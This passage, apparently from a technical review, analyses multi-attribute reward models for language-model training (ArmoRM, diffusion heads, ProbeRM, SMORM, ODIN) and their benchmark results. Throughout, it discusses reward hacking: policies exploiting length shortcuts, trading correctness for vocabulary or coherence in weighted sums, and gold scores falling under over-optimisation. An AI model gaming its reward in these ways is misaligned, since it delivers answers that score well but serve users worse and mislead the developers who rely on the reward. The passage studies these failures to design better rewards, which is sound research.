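They chose λ for each attribute so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ would be the correlation times the attribute's standard deviation divided by verbosity's. For example, if helpfulness and verbosity scores had equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.6, λ would be 0.6. An answer whose verbosity score rose by 0.5 would then need to gain more than 0.3 in helpfulness for its corrected score to rise. The correction applies even when the extra length makes the answer better, and it removes the correlation only on average, for answers like those in UltraFeedback.

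ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. (Both scores include a group of older test sets at half weight, which is the main reason 89.0 is lower than the 90.4 in the comparison with SMORM.) The largest gains were on harder chat, from 65.1 to 76.8, and on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. Wang and colleagues didn't test the heads, the gating network and the verbosity correction separately, so we can't tell which produced the gain.

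### Learning from partly rated answers

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues kept ArmoRM's backbone and pooled ratings but replaced its linear heads with a small diffusion network. They added random noise to each answer's ratings and trained the network to predict that noise from the noisy ratings and the answer's features. To score a new answer, the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps. Scores vary slightly between runs, so the researchers averaged 32 runs and then averaged the 19 attributes.

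A mask of 19 ones and zeros marks which attributes have a rating. The loss for an answer is

loss = (sum of squared errors in predicted noise over the rated attributes) / (number of rated attributes).

A HelpSteer answer has ratings for five of the 19 attributes, which its mask marks with ones. The other 14 hold placeholder zeros and don't contribute to the loss. ArmoRM also skips missing ratings, but its heads learn independently. The attributes in the diffusion network share hidden layers, so a rating for one can improve the prediction of another.

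At scoring time, the researchers set every entry in the mask to one, although no training answer has all 19 ratings. The model scored 65.6 on RewardBench 2 this way, compared with 65.1 when they reproduced the masks from training. The difference is about as large as the random variation between runs.

All four models below use the same frozen backbone. PPE is the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness, and JudgeBench has correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions.

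| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, preference | PPE, correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bradley-Terry model | 62.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 64.3 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 60.6 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 53.2 | 62.3 |
| Diffusion head, attribute ratings | 65.6 | 62.5 | 63.8 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 66.2 |
| Diffusion head, preference pairs | 65.7 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 78.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 | 65.8 |

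On these newer tests, ArmoRM scores two points lower on average than the Bradley-Terry model it came from, so its 5.4-point gain on RewardBench was evidently not a general improvement in ranking.

The diffusion head with attribute ratings averages 1.9 points more than the original model, but most of that lead comes from RMB. Without RMB, the diffusion head averages 63.9 and the original model 63.1. Some baseline scores come from an earlier paper, so differences in procedure may have contributed to the gap. The researchers also tuned the diffusion network on RewardBench 2 itself.

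They also compared the two kinds of label at similar training sizes. The diffusion head averaged 65.1 with 284,000 rated samples and 65.8 with 273,000 preference pairs. But each pair contains two answers, so the fair comparison is between all 569,000 rated samples, which gave 66.2, and the 546,000 answers in the pairs, which gave 65.8. Both differences are small, and the labels come from different datasets.

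Variety in the training data made a larger difference. A diffusion head trained on 240,000 UltraFeedback samples scored 54.6 on RewardBench 2, while one trained on 284,000 samples from all the pooled sources scored 63.9. The pooled data have more attributes, more kinds of prompt and more raters, any of which could explain the gain.

The spread of scores across the 32 runs also helps identify which scores are uncertain. When the researchers set aside the 30% of RMB decisions with the most uncertain scores, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points. A developer who can get only a few human ratings could collect them for those uncertain answers, though the researchers didn't try this.

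### ProbeRM's rubric and ratings

In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models design the attributes as well as rate answers on them. They began with 70 preference pairs from the general part of HelpSteer3-Preference. For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote criteria that might explain the human choice. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then ranked the two answers by those criteria without seeing which one people had preferred. If its choice differed from the human one, GPT-6.1 Sol revised the criteria, with up to ten attempts per pair.

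This produced acceptable criteria for 68 of the 70 pairs, but the test is easy to pass, because a judge that picked at random would choose the preferred answer at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time.

An algorithm then selected 29 of the 68 sets of criteria, adding a set only if it differed enough from those already chosen. GPT-6.1 Sol rewrote these as 25 general criteria, five for each of five attributes:

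- Accuracy covers factual errors, inconsistent figures and invented sources.
- Compliance means following the instructions, including limits on length and format.
- Clarity covers structure, wording and the absence of filler.
- Coverage means dealing with every part of the request in enough detail.
- Fidelity means keeping to the setting, tone and roles in the prompt.

The backbones were versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tuned each one as a Bradley-Terry model on 95,017 pairs from Skywork-Reward and HelpSteer3-Preference, then froze all the weights. For the tuning they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

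GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash each rated the answers in 10,000 pairs from 1 to 5 on every attribute, and the average of the two ratings was the training target. The researchers trained the heads on 9,400 of these pairs (18,800 answers), all of which they had also used to tune the backbone. They used the other 600 pairs, which they had held out from that tuning, to decide when to stop training.

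Each head reads features from six layers of the backbone. From each layer, it takes the features at the end of the answer and the average over all the answer's tokens. This gives 30,720 numbers for the smaller backbone and 49,152 for the larger one. With z for these features, the score is

score = 1 + 4 × σ(w · z + b),

which always lies between 1 and 5. The reward is the plain average of the five scores. A head has more weights than there are rated answers, so it could simply memorise the ratings, which is why the stopping point matters.

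ProbeRM does not use the rubric after training. The backbone processes each answer once, and all five heads use the result. On the full set of benchmarks, this made ProbeRM 17 to 21 times faster than AutoRubric, which uses a language model to apply written criteria to the answers.

### Where the gain comes from

Wang and colleagues averaged the results of four benchmarks: RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and a set of 1,000 pairs from educational applications, in which professional teachers chose the better answer.

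| Model | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise model, no ratings | 61.25 | 62.46 |
| Five heads on the original, untuned backbone | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| One head trained on the average rating | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Five heads | 66.02 | 68.06 |

The five heads beat the pairwise model by 4.77 points at the smaller size and 5.60 at the larger. A single head trained on the average of the five ratings beats it by 4.60 and 4.52 points, so separate heads add only 0.17 and 1.08. Each score in the table has a sampling error of roughly 0.7 points. The error in the difference between two models is smaller because they answer the same questions, but 0.17 is still too little to count as a gain.

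There is an algebraic reason why separate heads add so little. If the heads were ordinary linear regressions on the same frozen features, each would have weights M⁻¹b, as in the analysis of SMORM, where M doesn't depend on the ratings and b is linear in them. Averaging the weights of five such heads would therefore give the same weights, and so the same reward, as training one head on the average rating.

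ProbeRM's heads differ slightly from ordinary regressions because they have a sigmoid, a slightly different loss and separate stopping points. Any advantage of five heads over one has to come from such details. Attribute ratings could improve the ranking in other designs, for example if the backbone is also trained on them, as in SMORM, or if the weights change with the prompt, as in ArmoRM.

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model-written ratings, whether or not they are split up. The step from the pairwise model to the single head also changed the loss and the features, but the extra layers explain little of the benefit, since five heads that read only the last layer still scored 65.18 and 67.88. A head trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same features and the same 9,400 pairs would show how much the ratings contribute, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

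Even more surprisingly, heads on an untuned backbone, an ordinary language model, beat the pairwise model by about 3.5 points, although the pairwise model had learned from ten times as many pairs. Tuning the backbone on those pairs first, which is supposed to be the basis of the method, added only 1.3 and 2.1 points.

But the pairwise model is a weak baseline. An older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters and a single output, trained on a similar number of pairs, averages 64.70 on the same four benchmarks. Its successor from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family uses the same Qwen3-8B backbone as ProbeRM and was trained on millions of pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that this successor scores 78.2 on RewardBench 2, 82.6 on RM-Bench and 73.4 on JudgeBench. ProbeRM scores 69.5, 73.0 and 65.3 on those benchmarks. A small number of model-written ratings can improve a modest reward model, but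 they don't replace a very large collection of good pairs.

The best evidence for the ratings comes from the educational pairs, because teachers chose the better answers without involving a language model. ProbeRM agreed with the teachers on 61.5% of pairs at the smaller size and 64.4% at the larger, compared with 56.5% for the older Skywork model. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison doesn't include the newer Skywork model.

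### Does each head respond to its own attribute?

If separate heads don't improve the ranking, their value lies in showing what is wrong with an answer. To test whether they do this, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-4.1-flash damage each of 200 good answers in five ways, one for each attribute. Human reviewers checked and corrected the edits. The table shows how far each head's score fell on average for the smaller model, on the scale from 1 to 5.

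| Damaged attribute | Accuracy head | Compliance head | Clarity head | Coverage head | Fidelity head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In every row, the score for the damaged attribute fell the most, and it fell for 87.5% to 100% of the answers. The researchers conclude that the heads distinguish the five attributes. In a second check, which supports this conclusion, they removed what each attribute's score shares with the other four. Each head's score still correlated most strongly with the ratings for its own attribute, at 0.59 to 0.79.

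All five heads' scores fell most when the edit damaged clarity. The accuracy score dropped by 0.63 for unclear writing but by only 0.15 for factual errors. The edits may not have been equally severe, so these figures don't prove that the accuracy head is four times as sensitive to clarity. Still, a low accuracy score isn't enough to conclude that an answer contains a factual error. For each type of edit, the other four heads' scores fell on average by 51% to 74% as much as the score of the head it targeted, so a single flaw lowers all five scores.

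Another limitation of the test is that DeepSeek-4.1-flash both supplied half of the ratings and made the edits. If its ratings and edits reflect a mistaken standard of accuracy, the heads could learn that standard and still pass. The human review reduces this risk, but the researchers report no comparison between the five scores and human ratings of the same attributes, and the teachers who judged the educational pairs gave only an overall preference.

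Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The rubric comes from 70 general pairs, so it has to generalise to cover code and mathematics, and it applies the same criteria to every prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol is a closed model that may change, so other researchers can't audit its ratings or reliably reproduce them. Averaging two whole-number ratings leaves only nine possible values per attribute.

### Errors that model raters share

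Two raters are better than one only to the extent that they make different errors. If each rater's errors have variance s² and the correlation between them is ρ, the average of the two ratings has an error variance of

s² × (1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging the ratings of two model raters halves the error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average keeps 90% of the variance, and averaging a thousand raters would still leave about 80%. Heads trained on these averages also learn the errors that the raters share.

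Model raters share many errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models rate answers that people had already rated. On the HelpSteer2 attributes, four models agreed with one another at an average weighted kappa of 0.66, but agreed with the human labels at only 0.31. One of the four was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, apparently the same model that rated answers for ProbeRM.

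The researchers then examined the 84 most confident errors that one rater, a classifier called Jev, made across seven datasets. Three language models from different companies gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The median rating of several models was never significantly more accurate than the best model's rating.

The human labels may explain some of the low agreement. In HelpSteer2, the correctness labels are almost the same as the helpfulness labels, so a model that judged correctness alone would disagree with the human correctness labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also gave the models their own criteria instead of the human annotators' instructions, so the models may have missed conventions that the annotators followed. The models may therefore be right in some cases where they differ from people, but their low agreement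 with people still shows that agreement between two models is poor evidence that either is right.

The reliability of model-written ratings also varies by attribute. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a small study of 24 explanations of software failures, found that three model raters matched people well on whether an explanation identified the cause, but were too lenient on brevity, passing about 90% of the explanations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports particularly weak agreement between models on cultural sensitivity. A reward model trained on such ratings gives one score per attribute, but the scores don't show which attributes had unreliable labels.

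Model-written ratings can also show a halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer influences all its ratings. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models on 2,377 student essays and found this effect in their ratings of separate writing skills. Asking for each rating in a separate call roughly halved the effect, from a median residual correlation of 0.31 to 0.16. Human raters show it too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models were worse than humans on the same essays and skills.

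*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) likewise found that two models separated four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, but the models grouped the qualities differently. The experts' ratings grouped coherence with relevance, and consistency with fluency. Two sets of ratings can therefore separate qualities equally sharply without measuring the same things.

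More ratings from the same model don't solve this problem. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two ratings per essay were enough for a stable score, but the models' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. A rating can also agree with human labels for the wrong reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a predictor using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. One of these datasets consisted of human votes, so human labels don't guarantee validity either.

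A few human labels can correct some of the error in model-written ratings. Sunkavalli measured how much harsher or more lenient each model was than people, and adjusted its scores to match. On a 1,000-point scale, the typical error fell from 191 to 167 with ten human-scored essays per model, but only to 160 with a hundred. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher, so only the errors that remain after this adjustment matter for a reward model.

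## Why might attribute scores be harder to exploit than a single score?

Attribute ratings hardly improve ranking accuracy, so the case for collecting them depends largely on whether they make a reward harder to exploit. Researchers have offered four reasons why they might. A policy might have to improve on every attribute at once, several scores might carry more information than one, the network might learn from the ratings why an answer is better, and a developer might be able to isolate an unwanted attribute, such as length, and leave it out of the reward.

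Multi-attribute reward models usually combine their linear heads in a fixed weighted sum. This sum can rise without every attribute improving, and it is mathematically equivalent to a single linear head. Any protection against exploitation must therefore come from what the network learns from the attribute ratings, or from leaving a head out of the sum. *ODIN* (2024) provides the most direct evidence for leaving out a head, but it covers only answer length.

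### Must the policy improve on every attribute?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a multi-attribute reward forces a policy to balance the attributes. In their example, a policy can't maximise the total by raising helpfulness while neglecting verbosity.

But a weighted sum lets a gain on one attribute pay for a loss on another. To score RewardBench answers with their 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, Wang and colleagues used

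score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity.

Here are two invented answers to one question:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Weighted sum | Lowest of the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and accurate | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5.90 | 3 |
| Academic, with a false claim | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6.20 | 2 |

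On the annotators' scale, a correctness rating of 3 means the answer contains nothing misleading, and a 2 means it mixes correct and incorrect information. The complexity rating describes the vocabulary, from 1 for simple words to 3 for the language of a university student. The false claim lowers the worse answer's score by 0.8 points and the academic vocabulary raises it by 1.1, so it scores 0.3 higher than the better answer. With a KL coefficient λ of 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the worse answer relative to the better one by e^3, or about 20.

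Wang and colleagues dropped complexity and verbosity when they trained policies, which rules out this trade but leaves others. Losing a point of correctness can be offset by gaining 1.2 points of helpfulness or 1.8 points of coherence. People's ratings of helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise and fall together, so few ordinary answers gain helpfulness while losing correctness. However, only the predicted helpfulness has to rise, and a linear head can predict scores above 4.

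Zhang and colleagues' plain average is more permissive, because one extra point of verbosity makes up for losing a point of correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the same weakness in a sum of five rewards, where a model can earn the easy points while correctness falls.

Taking the minimum of the three quality scores would rank the accurate answer higher, and no gain in coherence could change that. But the minimum doesn't require every score to improve. If an answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, it can lose a point of correctness without lowering the reward. A single noisy head can also determine the reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the minimum of correctness and a second reward, such as brevity, and correctness still collapsed in three of four mathematics settings.

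A gentler alternative comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They replace each score before adding it to the others:

new score = log σ(score − reference score),

where the reference is the score of an answer that is already good enough. Suppose answer A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while answer B has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw Bradley-Terry scores, measured from the reference, add up to 4.39 for both answers, so B's strength on harmlessness fully makes up for its weakness on helpfulness. The new scores add up to log(0.9 × 0.9) for A and log(0.45 × 0.99) for B, which favours A by a factor of 1.8. The sum is now the log-probability that the answer is good on both counts, provided that the two judgements are independent for a given answer.

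Their experiments suggest that compensation does happen. Policies trained on a weighted sum of the raw scores often did much better on one property than on the other, and the transformed scores gave more balanced results. Each property was scored by its own small Bradley-Terry model, so the experiments test the rule for adding scores, not attribute ratings.

A weaker version of Zhang and colleagues' argument holds. If a policy exploits one of five equally weighted heads, the average rises by only a fifth of that head's error. Averaging also reduces random error, but by less when the heads make the same errors, which heads on a shared backbone tend to do.

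To test the claim that a policy must improve on every attribute, researchers could save its answers at several points in training and have people rate them on each attribute. If the claim holds, all the quality ratings should rise with the reward. If the correctness ratings fall while the reward rises, the policy is trading correctness for higher scores on other attributes.

### Do several outputs carry more information than one?

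With five scores instead of one, a developer can see correctness fall even if the total rises. But the policy is trained only on the total, and if the scores come from linear heads on one backbone, a single head could produce the same total.

Let f be the feature vector for an answer. Head k has weights w_k and a constant b_k, so its score is w_k · f + b_k. With a fixed weight a_k for each attribute, the reward is

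a₁(w₁ · f + b₁) + … + a₅(w₅ · f + b₅) = (a₁w₁ + … + a₅w₅) · f + (a₁b₁ + … + a₅b₅).

The first bracket on the right is a single list of weights, as long as any one head's list, and the second is a single number.

An example with two features shows that a weighted sum of linear attribute heads is equivalent to a single linear head. Suppose a correctness head has weights (0.9, 0.1), a verbosity head has weights (0.1, 0.8), and the reward is 0.8 × correctness − 0.4 × verbosity. An answer with features (2, 3) scores 2.1 for correctness and 2.6 for verbosity, so its reward is 1.68 − 1.04 = 0.64. The combined head has weights (0.68, −0.24) and gives the same reward, 1.36 − 0.72 = 0.64. The two calculations agree for every answer, so best-of-n sampling and PPO would find the same flaws in both.

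Each of SMORM's three ways of scoring amounts to a single head on the same features, and averaging the pairwise and attribute scores averages their weights. If attribute labels make such a reward harder to exploit, they must do so by changing the features or producing a better set of combined weights, not by increasing the number of outputs.

The equivalence fails when the combination isn't a fixed linear sum:

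- ArmoRM's attribute weights depend on the prompt, so each prompt has its own combined head. Among answers to the same prompt, the policy still faces a single linear score.
- ProbeRM's heads have a sigmoid, which keeps each score between 1 and 5. Raising the input to the sigmoid from 0 to 1 adds 0.92 points, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.12. A policy therefore gains little by pushing a high score higher, and no single linear head reproduces the sum.
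- The minimum and the sum of log-sigmoid scores are also non-linear, and both limit how far one attribute can pay for another.

Research on ensembles, which combine several predictions of the same overall score, offers some evidence. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter backbone reduced over-optimisation compared with ordinary PPO, and did about as well as three separate reward models. If the three heads are averaged, this benefit must come from how they were trained, because the average of linear heads is itself a single linear head.

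*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes an ensemble in which each member also has its own small LoRA changes to the backbone. The members then have different features, so a single head on one set of features can no longer replace them. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison found such ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. Different features thus seem to help more than extra heads.

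A fair test of whether predicting attributes separately helps would compare two reward models with trainable backbones, trained on the same rated answers. One would have five heads, and the other a single head that predicts the weighted sum of the ratings. If policies begin to over-optimise the five-head model later than the single-head model, then predicting the attributes separately has improved the features. Comparing a sum of the five heads' outputs with a non-linear combination of them would show what the separate outputs themselves contribute.

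### Do ratings teach the network why an answer is better?

A preference pair records which answer won but not why. In an example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3, 4 and 2. From a preference for "No" alone, a network could learn that it is the more accurate answer. The ratings rule this out because both answers have the same correctness score.

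A reward model trained on pairs can learn shortcuts because any feature that helps predict the preferred answer lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. In *ODIN*'s test data, the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would be about 66% accurate. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 7 billion parameters reached only 70.1%.

Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer in 66% of pairs, and a network can detect which answer is longer. It also has a rough sign of which is more correct, which matches the annotators' choice in 60% of pairs. If the two clues err independently, the loss is lowest when being longer adds log(0.66/0.34), or 0.66, to the score gap and seeming more correct adds log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. A longer answer that seems less correct then scores about 0.25 higher than its rival. These weights predict the annotators' choices as well as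 the two clues allow. They become a problem in policy training, because the policy can add length without adding the quality that used to come with it.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features", because they remain when many human criteria are combined into one number. Length is one of them. In Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on raw Bradley-Terry scores for helpfulness wrote more of their answers as lists. Policies trained for harmlessness often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

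Attribute ratings can make shortcuts less useful because each rating is a separate target. Suppose a network predicts correctness one point too high and coherence one point too low. If it predicted only the sum of the two ratings, the errors would cancel and the loss would be zero. With separate targets, the squared errors add up to 2, so training pushes the backbone towards features that distinguish the two qualities. Wang and colleagues argue similarly in the HelpSteer2 paper that predicting verbosity helps the model separate it from overall quality.

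Training a verbosity head encourages the backbone to represent verbosity clearly, but it doesn't stop the correctness head from using the same features. ArmoRM had a verbosity head, yet most of its other scores still rose with verbosity.

An effect of the dataset can also be mistaken for an effect of the label format. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between an answer's length in characters and its helpfulness rating is 0.08, so length accounts for 0.7% of the variation in ratings. In the original HelpSteer dataset, the correlation was 0.20 and length accounted for 3.8%. Relying on length would therefore do little to help a reward model predict HelpSteer2 ratings, but the same would be true of a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs made from those ratings.

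Zhang and colleagues found that policies trained against SMORM's pairwise head alone did about as well as those trained against the average of both heads, which fits the idea that ratings improve the features. The attribute scores therefore seem unnecessary once the reward model is trained, and any benefit from the ratings has to reach the policy through the shared backbone or the pairwise head's weights. However, the result doesn't show that the ratings taught the backbone to separate length from quality.

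A controlled experiment could test this. Researchers would train a pairwise head and an attribute head together, once with the real ratings and once with the same ratings shuffled among the answers, which keeps the amount of text and computing the same. They would then pad good answers with empty sentences, or add headings and lists without changing the content. If these edits change the pairwise score less after training with the real ratings than after training with the shuffled ones, the real ratings have weakened the shortcut. Policies trained against that model should also produce less padding for the same gain in gold score.

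### Can a developer isolate an unwanted attribute and drop it?

*ODIN* describes a reward model with a quality head and a length head on one backbone. It learns from ordinary preference pairs and needs no attribute ratings, because a program can count the tokens in an answer. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

ranking loss = −log σ(gap in quality score + gap in length score)

length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

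orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|.

The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores. The length loss pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length and the length score towards a correlation of 1. The orthogonality loss pushes the two heads' weights, w_Q and w_L, towards being at right angles. The researchers normalise the weights because a quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both penalties.

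While the network learns to rank pairs, the length head can account for whatever part of people's preferences length explains, so the quality head doesn't have to. The benefit comes from then discarding the length head and using only the quality score during policy training. Adding the second head doesn't by itself make the reward model more expressive, since the sum of two linear heads is still one linear head. *ODIN* suggests that the sum should have better capacity than a single head, but that doesn't follow.

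The researchers trained Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The correlation in the table is Kendall's rank correlation, which is zero when score and length are unrelated.

| Reward model | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, preferred answer longer | Accuracy, preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
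| Single head | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Quality head, length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Quality head, length and orthogonality losses | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. This may be because these pairs are harder, or because the researchers calculated the correlation across answers to many prompts, which can hide a bias towards longer answers within each prompt.

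For example, suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5. Across all four answers, the correlation between score and length is zero, yet the longer answer scores higher for both prompts. Bradley-Terry training permits this because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change the loss. Measuring the correlation within pairs would show whether longer answers to the same prompt score higher.

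The researchers also trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those of the starting model on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the researchers plotted the best result at each average length. From 210 tokens upwards, policies trained with the quality head did better than those trained with the single-head model, even though the single-head policies were tuned more, including with limits on the reward and a penalty on length.

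Eight college students then compared answers of roughly equal length from the quality-head policies and from policies trained with a length penalty. They preferred the quality-head policies at all three lengths tested, and the margin grew with length. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Among policies averaging 230 tokens, those trained with the quality head scored 49.86 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and those trained with the single-head model scored 49.85.

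These results are good evidence that removing length from a reward improves the policy, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They are weaker evidence for attribute ratings, because length can be counted exactly, while flattery or false confidence would need noisy ratings from humans or models. The method also works only on a flaw that the developer has already identified. Zhang and colleagues, who used ODIN as a baseline, concluded that correcting for length alone does not prevent reward hacking.

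Developers using HelpSteer2-style heads can drop an attribute from the reward by setting its weight to zero, as Wang and colleagues did with verbosity. After PPO with that reward, their policy's answers averaged 1,497 characters, compared with 1,514 before. We would expect this if the reward no longer favoured length, but training lasted only 64 steps, and they had no comparison run that included verbosity. Setting the weight to zero also does less than ODIN, because it doesn't remove any preference for length from the remaining heads. A negative weight on verbosity would offset such a preference, but could reward answers for being too short.

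The cleanest test would train two policies against the same trained ODIN model, one using the quality head alone as the reward and the other using the quality and length heads together. Because the reward model's backbone and training data would be identical, any difference between the policies would come from dropping length. If the gold score peaks higher and at a larger KL divergence with the quality head alone, dropping length has delayed over-optimisation. If the answers stay short but the gold score peaks at the same point, the policy is probably exploiting another flaw in the reward.

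## What happens when a policy is optimised against each kind?

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether attribute labels reduce over-optimisation. They optimised a small policy against several reward models and tracked its gold score. With a plain Bradley-Terry reward, the gold score often rose and then fell. With SMORM, their jointly trained model, the score kept rising, even when only the pairwise head supplied the reward. Averaging in the scores of a separately trained attribute model helped in policy training but hurt in best-of-n sampling.

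No policy in these experiments used an attribute model as its only reward, so they show what attribute labels add to a pairwise reward, but not how an attribute reward performs under optimisation alone. The closest evidence on that comes from human votes on policies trained with nine reward models, where the two multi-attribute models came fifth and last.

### The test design

The design comes from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRM. The policy is Gemma-2B, and the reward models have a Gemma-2B or Mistral-7B backbone. PPO trains the policy for one pass over 20,000 samples from Unified-Feedback. Another 1,000 prompts are for testing, including best-of-n sampling with n from 1 to 405. The gold score comes from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

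Zhang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. Only the learning rate, the length of the run and PPO's limit on the size of each update kept the policy near its starting point. Most developers use a penalty, so this stress test exposes a reward model's flaws sooner than ordinary training would. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acts like early stopping, so a reward model that fails this test might still be usable in a run that stops at the peak.

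For the in-distribution tests, the reward models trained on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the policy's prompts. For the out-of-distribution tests, they trained on the 80,000 Skywork pairs, while the policy's prompts still came from Unified-Feedback. SMORM also trained on HelpSteer2 ratings in both cases. In the out-of-distribution test with Gemma, the researchers kept only ratings of answers that already appeared in the Skywork pairs, so SMORM had no extra text to train on. They describe no such filter for the in-distribution tests, where SMORM probably had thousands of additional answers.

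The two settings therefore differ in more than distribution. The out-of-distribution reward models had four times as many pairs, from a different collection.

### What happened to the gold score

Zhang and colleagues published their results as curves and didn't list gold scores, so the table summarises their written descriptions. "Averaged" means the mean of a Bradley-Terry model and a separately trained attribute model, and a dash means they described no result.

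| Reward | In distribution, PPO | In distribution, best-of-n (Gemma) | Out of distribution, PPO (Gemma) | Out of distribution, best-of-n (Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Slow rise, then fall | Falls | Low | Better than averaged |
| ODIN | – | – | Falls | Modest rise |
| GRM | Fast rise, then fall | Slow rise, then flat | Rises | Falls |
| Averaged | – | – | Steady rise | Rises, but worse than plain |
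| SMORM | Steady rise | Steady rise | Best | Best |

SMORM is the only reward model without a bad result in any column, whether the policy was optimised against its pairwise head alone or the average of both heads.

The last column implies that the plain Bradley-Terry model beat both GRM and ODIN, although both were designed to resist over-optimisation. The researchers don't discuss this, but they report that the averaged models beat GRM and ODIN in best-of-n sampling and that the plain model beat the averaged models. Either these defences do harm in this setting or the researchers' versions of them were weak.

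With the Mistral backbone, SMORM reached higher gold scores out of distribution than the plain model and GRM. This isn't evidence that ratings delay over-optimisation, because neither of those models clearly over-optimised. The result also complicates the paper's main claim that the out-of-distribution setting is harder. The plain model over-optimised in distribution after training on 20,000 pairs, but with Mistral it did not clearly do so out of distribution after training on 80,000. The size and quality of the Skywork data may have mattered more than the mismatch between prompts.

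No independent group appears to have repeated the SMORM experiments, so the evidence that attribute ratings help here comes from one paper. The weakness of the plain Bradley-Terry baseline is less disputed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also argues that the baseline's overconfident scores lead to over-optimisation and that its reliance on spurious correlations makes it easy to exploit.

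### Why averaging helped in one test and hurt in the other

Best-of-n sampling depends heavily on how accurately the reward ranks ordinary answers. Suppose that gold and proxy scores follow bell curves. The best of 405 answers by proxy score is then about 2.96 standard deviations above average on the proxy, and its expected gold score is

2.96 × correlation between proxy and gold.

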